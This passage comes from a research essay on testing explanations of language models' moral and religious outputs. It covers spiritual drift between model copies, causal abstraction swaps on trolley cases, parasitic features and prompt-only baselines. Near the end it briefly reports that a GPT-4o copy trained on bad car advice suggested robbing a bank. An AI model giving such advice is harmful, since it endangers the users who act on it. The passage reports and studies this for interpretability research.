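where s_A and s_B are where A and B end up with their own copies, and m is where A ends up with B. The pull is 0 if A is unaffected and 1 if it moves all the way towards B's usual ending. It averaged 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, although the latter figure comes from only one of the 17 pairings. Claude Haiku also led its partners to comment more on the conversation itself.

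These results show that how a conversation ends depends on both speakers, as the feedback explanation requires. But when copies discussed a topic without assigned sides, each model settled at a characteristic position rather than becoming steadily more extreme. Feedback evidently does not amplify every bias, so the explanation must also cover why it would amplify a bias toward spiritual language.

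A person can also lead a model into spiritual language. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how one author drew Claude into extended spiritual exchanges with "modest coaxing", so a second copy is unnecessary if the partner is willing. Other extremes are harder to prompt, at least with Opus 4. Bowman tried to elicit the apocalyptic prophecies that other people had posted from conversations between Claudes, but got almost none. The bliss state kept appearing instead, which suggests that the model's own tendencies matter more than prompting toward an arbitrary extreme.

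Steering could test how much the drift still depends on the bias once the drift is under way. In the formula with r = 1.1, the tilt at the fifteenth reply is 3.2. Removing the bias from then on still leaves a tilt of 13.3 at the thirtieth reply, compared with 16.4 if the bias stays, because most of the growth comes from feedback. With r = 0.8, removing the bias at the same point lets the tilt fall from 0.48 to about 0.02. Researchers could find a direction for spiritual language and steer against it from halfway through a conversation, using just enough strength to cancel the bias in isolated replies. If the repetition explanation is right, steering at that stage should reduce the drift less than replacing the last few messages with varied text.

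None of the experiments described here on conversations between copies recorded or altered the models' activations. Lopez-Sola and colleagues recommend doing so as a next step. In the closest result, Lu and colleagues measured drift along the assistant axis, but in conversations with simulated users instead of copies.

Without measurements of this kind, even accurate estimates of r and b would describe the transcripts without explaining the computation that produced them. Feedback above 1 could arise because attention heads copy the partner's phrases, because features for a mystical speaker grow stronger with each message, or because post-training favours enthusiastic agreement, and all three could produce the same curve. Recording activations along the relevant directions at every turn, including Kim and colleagues' consciousness vector, would show which activation changes before the language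 does. Holding that activation at its starting value throughout the conversation would show whether the drift depends on it.

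## What a tested model of moral and religious output would require

A rule that reproduces a language model's verdicts explains little unless its quantities correspond to something inside the network. A tested model of the behaviour would need an algorithm precise enough to be proved wrong, a mapping from each of its variables to a part of the network, and correct predictions for prompts and interventions not used to build it.

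Most findings so far supply only one of these. Yu and colleagues' Care direction could be a variable in an algorithm, but nobody has written down that algorithm. Goel and colleagues describe an algorithm, a weighted head count, but the neurons they matched to it contribute little to the model's output.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) combines these requirements in one theory. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. The aim is a simpler description that people can follow and that still matches what happens inside the network.

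### Swapping one variable

Consider an algorithm for trolley problems: intervene if more lives are saved than lost and no one is used as a means. Someone is used as a means if the plan works only because the trolley hits them, as when a bystander pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body stops it. In the lever case, the death of the person on the side track is a side effect, since the plan would work just as well if the track were empty. The algorithm has two variables and gives these verdicts:

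| Case | More saved than lost | Someone used as a means | Intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever: five saved, one dies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Push a man: five saved, one dies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pull a lever: one saved, five die | No | No | No |
| Push five people: one saved, five die | No | Yes | No |

A chat model might give the same four verdicts for other reasons, such as answering "no" to any prompt that contains the word "push". An interchange intervention can help distinguish between these explanations. It is a form of activation patching in which an algorithm specifies in advance what effect each patch should have. Here the researcher patches the activations that supposedly represent "used as a means" from the pushing case into the lever case.

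Making the same swap in the algorithm leaves "more saved than lost" true and makes "used as a means" true, so the verdict changes from yes to no. If the model's verdict also changes to no, the swap came out as predicted. The score over many pairs of cases is

accuracy = swaps where model and algorithm give the same verdict / all swaps

which Geiger and colleagues call interchange intervention accuracy. Swapping a case with itself changes nothing, so on such pairs the score is just the ordinary rate of agreement.

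They demonstrate the method on a small network whose weights they set by hand. The network takes two pairs of shapes and should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Given two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, it outputs "false". If they replace the activations that represent whether the first pair matches with those from an input where the first pair differs, the output becomes "true", as the algorithm predicts. With three shapes and four positions there are 81 inputs, so a computer can check every swap. That is impossible for a language model, so the choice of test cases matters a great deal.

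### What a high score can hide

Each of the four trolley cases can receive a swap from any of the four, including itself, which gives 16 combinations. The algorithm predicts a changed verdict in only four of them. Swapping an irrelevant neuron would never change the verdict, so it would match the algorithm's prediction in the other 12 and score 75 percent. Accuracy on the swaps that should change the verdict therefore needs to be reported separately.

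Using only the two textbook cases creates a worse problem. In both, more people are saved than lost, so "someone is used as a means" is true exactly when the verdict is no. Late-layer activations that hold the verdict would then predict whether someone is used as a means with 100 percent accuracy, even if they don't represent that fact.

The lever case that kills five to save one can distinguish the two possibilities, because the verdict is no even though nobody is used as a means. Researchers can copy the activations being tested from that case into the ordinary lever case. The verdict should stay yes if those activations represent whether someone is used as a means, as the algorithm proposes, and change to no if they hold the finished verdict.

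Physical contact is another rival variable, because the pushing cases involve it and the lever cases don't. Two other cases can separate contact from using someone as a means. In the loop case, which comes from philosophy, the side track loops back towards the five and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. Nobody touches him, but his body saves the others. In the reverse case, someone running to the lever accidentally knocks a bystander off the bridge. If swaps from this accident case turn yes into no and swaps from the loop case do not, the variable is contact, and the proposed algorithm is wrong. Philosophers dispute whether the loop case uses the man as a means, so researchers would have to state their definition before running the test.

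Researchers who keep adding cases until the score looks good will also overstate it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes evaluating causal claims with anytime-valid statistics, whose guarantees hold however often researchers check the results and whenever they stop testing.

### Searching for the variable

In a large model, no single set of neurons is likely to hold "used as a means" and nothing else. Researchers therefore search for a direction v that carries it, and swap only the projection onto that direction:

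h' = h_lever + (v · h_push − v · h_lever) v

With v = (0.6, 0.8), a lever activation of (1, 2) has a projection of 2.2 and a pushing activation of (4, 1) has a projection of 3.2. The swap moves the lever activation by 1 along v, to (1.6, 2.8), and leaves the component perpendicular to v unchanged. The usual method for finding the direction is distributed alignment search, which keeps the model and the algorithm fixed and trains the direction until the swaps come out as predicted, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applied this search to Llama and concluded that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as the days of the week.

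The search optimises the same score that researchers then report as evidence. Testing on new pairs guards against memorised examples, but not against a search flexible enough to find any algorithm in any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function instead of a rotation, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that gives the right outputs maps perfectly onto every network that solves the task.

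They also showed this in practice, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, swaps came out as predicted 100 percent of the time, even in untrained language models with random weights. A random network still preserves information about its input, so a powerful mapping can compute the answer itself and then pick an activation that produces the desired word.

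The standard reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as the rotation above. In the same experiments, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear mappings for this reason, and adds that researchers can compare the size of a linear edit with the changes that ordinary swaps produce. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. This gives the restriction some support, but researchers who search only for linear variables will mostly find linear ones. A useful control for any moral experiment would be to repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights, where the score should fall sharply.

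### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

Restricting the mapping doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes swaps that succeed by joining two unrelated directions. One direction separates the inputs but plays no part in the task, and the other controls the output.

Their main example uses a deliberately absurd algorithm in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject takes a plural one. Suppose a model's activations have two entries. The first is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and the model doesn't use it to choose the verb. The second controls the verb, which is plural when this entry is positive. It is −0.5 for both subjects because both are singular. Replacing the man's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the woman's changes his activation from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), given that hers is (1,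 −0.5). The verb then becomes plural. The swap turns a difference in gender into a change in number, although the model itself never connects the two.

The researchers used a class of mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations and found such a feature in Pythia-1B, a small language model that handles English verbs correctly. They also found one that could easily have misled a researcher. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Swapping the "carry" variable from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, into Llama-3.1-8B's run on 27 + 64 should turn 91 into 81, and the mapping they found produced such changes reliably. But deleting the two dimensions it relied on barely lowered the model's accuracy at addition, from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model hardly needed the feature to add, even though the feature could control the answer.

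Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that backup routes could explain part of that result. As a second check, they move activations to many points across the two dimensions and record the output at each. For real subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce the matching verbs. But for the parasitic features, the direction that separates the inputs is perpendicular to the direction that changes the output.

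This could happen with a moral variable. A model might represent whether someone is used as a means because that helps it summarise stories, while its verdicts depend on the word "push". A search could then link the direction for being used as a means to whatever makes "no" more likely, and the swaps would come out as predicted. Researchers should also set the variable to "no one is used" during ordinary runs on pushing cases. If the algorithm is right, the model should start recommending the push. They should also run the deletion test and compare the result with deleting the same number of random directions.

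### Many explanations of one behaviour

Even when every swap works for the right reason, another algorithm might pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

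One way to compute this is "at least one, but not both", and another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers tried just two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect swap accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Starting from the network instead, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour without the remaining neurons and connections. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of one trivial task.

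Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once lowered the number, but only up to about four tasks. Language models are much larger than these networks and perform many more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in language models, but think that anyone who expects this has to show why.

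One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets us predict and control the behaviour. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that are based on different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. For moral competence, I think whether uniqueness matters depends on how the rival explanations differ.

The rules "intervene if more are saved and no one is used" and "refuse if fewer are saved or someone is used" arrange the same facts in a different order, so a model that followed either would be responding to the same considerations. But an explanation based on use as a means and one based on contact differ on whether the model responds to a moral consideration at all. These two make different predictions for the looping track, so a set of cases that included it would distinguish them. The greater danger is that an explanation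 based on irrelevant facts could match the preferred algorithm on every case tested. More varied cases reduce that risk but don't remove it.

As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement between a model and an algorithm under corresponding interventions doesn't necessarily show where the model represents each variable. That may not matter for predicting verdicts, but it matters to a developer who wants to remove a bias by editing one place in the model.

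### Tracing circuits across many prompts

Swaps test an algorithm that somebody has already thought of, and there is no systematic method for choosing candidates. Attribution graphs can suggest some. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source tools stopped at 2 billion. Users supply only a prompt, and the library can trace the difference between two logits, such as those for "yes" and "no", which suits a moral verdict better than tracing one word.

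A researcher could build graphs for several hundred dilemmas that vary the number of lives, the method and the wording independently. A feature that contributes to "no" in the pushing and looping cases, but is missing from the graphs for ordinary lever cases, would be a good candidate for representing "used as a means", unlike a feature found only in prompts with the word "push". Comparing many graphs would also show whether a model uses the same route for all dilemmas or a different one for each setting.

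How much a graph explains depends on its error terms, which cover whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence on the output comes from these terms. It would help if studies reported that share for each verdict. The graphs normally hold attention fixed, but some groups have begun to add dictionaries for it. Long prompts are also a practical obstacle, because the number of active features grows with the length of the text and moral cases often need a page of background.

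### Putting activations into words

Other language models usually write the labels for features and neurons, and some pipelines test those labels. Dasdan and colleagues used neuron descriptions from one such pipeline. In it, a fine-tuned model drafts several descriptions of the passages on which a neuron is most active. A simulator then predicts the neuron's activity from each description, and the pipeline keeps the description that yields the most accurate prediction.

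This is a real check, but it uses general text rather than trolley problems. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the titles for groups of neurons from shortened versions of the descriptions, and no step checks those titles against the activity of any neuron. A title such as "moral responsibility" could therefore be two summaries removed from the evidence. A bad label does less damage in a swap experiment, because researchers use it only to choose what to swap and then use the verdicts to test that choice.

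A more ambitious approach is to use an activation decoder, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them, or answer questions about them, in ordinary sentences. Given an activation from the middle of the pushing case, a decoder might write "the man's death is what stops the trolley". That sentence relates the death to the rescue, which a list of active concepts such as "death" and "trolley" does not. Decoders might therefore offer a way to produce the log of a system's attitudes that Chalmers wants.

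However, a fluent decoder could recognise the trolley problem from a few traces and fill in the rest from its own training. Swaps can test for this too. If researchers insert the pushing case's value for "used as a means" into a lever activation, an accurate decoder should describe a lever and a death that stops the trolley, while one guessing from the topic would probably describe the familiar lever problem. Comparing the decoder's descriptions with those of a model that had seen only the prompt would also help.

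### Reasoning that runs for thousands of tokens

All these methods are easiest to apply to a single forward pass, the computation that yields one token. A reasoning model may run thousands of passes before it answers, and the meaning of its activations can change during them. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied this in QwQ-32B, which often writes 15,000 to 20,000 tokens per puzzle. The puzzles involve stacking blocks, with the actions renamed so that "pick up" might become "attack".

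Early in the reasoning, the model's activations for "attack" had little in common with those for the same action under other names. Their similarity increased over about 7,000 tokens and then levelled off. When the researchers inserted late versions of these activations into early stages of the reasoning, accuracy rose from 33 percent to as much as 43 percent, so the change helped the model reach correct answers.

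Accuracy also ranged from 5 to 47 percent depending on the names, an effect similar to that of vocabulary traps. It was lowest when the new words belonged together in some other domain, such as gardening or legal proceedings. Words that already formed a coherent story seem to have been harder for the model to reinterpret.

A direction for "used as a means" that researchers found at the end of a question might therefore no longer have the same meaning 7,000 tokens later. The mapping would have to include the stage of reasoning, and researchers would have to repeat the swaps at several stages. They can't feasibly build a graph for every token at this length, but they can use the written text to choose where to look. They could cut the reasoning short at different points to find the sentence after which the verdict rarely changes, then concentrate the swaps just before it.

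### Where a mechanism comes from

Testing an algorithm in a finished assistant doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training produced it. Running the same swaps on the base model could help, but base models often write text too different to compare. Kharlapenko and colleagues avoided this problem by having QwQ-32B and its base model read identical reasoning that QwQ had written. The base model's activations changed in much the same way, but slightly more slowly. This suggests that the base model already had most of the ability to adapt, and that later training taught it to write the long texts that use this ability.

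A moral version would give a base model and the assistant trained from it the same dilemma and few paragraphs of reasoning, then swap "used as a means" in both. If the swap changed the next word of the verdict in both models, pretraining had already connected that consideration to the judgment. If a direction separated the cases in both models but the swap changed the verdict's next word only in the assistant, post-training probably made the connection, as Weng and colleagues' results suggest it does for harm and refusal.

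Training-data tracing goes a step further back, to the documents. One family of methods estimates how the probability of an answer would have changed if a given document had counted slightly more in training:

influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(document)

Here g is the change in the model's weights that would most quickly make a text more probable, and H corrects for how sensitive the training objective is to each change. A document has a large positive influence if learning it pushed the weights in a direction that also favours the answer. For a model with billions of weights, H has too many entries to compute, so researchers approximate it. They also need access to the training data.

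Such estimates could show whether an assistant's statement that it has no faith comes more from example dialogues in post-training or from web text in which people discuss machines. They would not show how the model computes the statement, and documents can rank highly just because they share its wording. A convincing test would retrain the model without the highest-ranked documents and check whether the answer changes more than it does when random documents are removed. This is feasible for small models with published training data.

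### Belief and drift as algorithms

Professed belief can be tested in the same way. A simple algorithm would affirm belief in God if the question asks for the speaker's own view and the speaker is a believer. Researchers could take the value for "speaker" from a prompt in which the model plays a Jesuit and swap it into one where it answers as the default assistant. If the model uses this algorithm, its answer to "Do you believe in God?" should change to yes, but its answer to "What did Augustine teach about lying?" should stay the same, because that question does not ask for the speaker's view.

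This would help show whether Kim and colleagues' consciousness vector raises professed belief by changing the speaker, which their steering did not settle. Researchers could swap the speaker while holding the projection onto the vector fixed, then change the projection while holding the speaker fixed. If only swapping the speaker changed the answer, the speaker would be the better explanation.

Explaining spiritual drift requires an algorithm with a variable that carries over from one reply to the next, such as the tilt x in the feedback formula. The swap would take the tilt from late in one conversation and insert it early in another. With a feedback of 1.1 and a bias of 0.1, inserting a tilt of 3 should produce a tilt of 1.1 × 3 + 0.1 = 3.4 in Claude's next reply, whatever the new conversation is about. If the tilt fell straight back to its usual early value, tilt alone could not sustain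 the drift.

### The predictor to beat

All this work takes a lot of effort, and much of a model's behaviour can be predicted without it. Someone could record a model's answers to 10,000 moral and religious questions and train a second language model to predict the first model's answers to new questions from the prompt alone. The second model would learn the first's preferences, sensitivity to wording and tendency to decline certain topics, without access to its activations. Goel and colleagues' head count shows how well a simple summary of past choices can predict a model's choices.

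A mechanistic model should have to predict verdicts better than the prompt-only predictor does. Since a verdict is a rate, both should predict how often the language model will answer yes. If the prompt-only predictor gives 90 percent for a new dilemma, the mechanistic model gives 60 percent and the true rate is 55 percent, their squared errors are 0.1225 and 0.0025. The better predictor is the one with the lower average squared error over many dilemmas. A fair comparison would also give the mechanistic model the prompts and past answers, because the aim is to find out what the activations add.

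Internal measurements may add very little on questions similar to the 10,000 already asked. They are more likely to help where past answers are a poor guide, so the test should hold out entire kinds of situation. For example, researchers could fit both predictors on trolley problems and medical cases, then test them on promises, inheritances and confessions. They could also test both after further training has changed the model. A copy of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, where GPT-4o's past answers would have predicted suggestions of freelance work. Researchers might have anticipated this from heightened activity in the copy's "toxic persona" feature.

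Interventions are the only area where the prompt-only predictor cannot succeed, because it gives the same answer whatever a researcher does to the activations. Mechanistic models share this advantage with parasitic features, so predicting the effects of swaps is no substitute for predicting answers to new prompts. A mechanistic model that predicted swaps well, but was no better than past answers at predicting verdicts on unfamiliar dilemmas, might still help developers change a model's verdicts but would give them little help in anticipating new ones.
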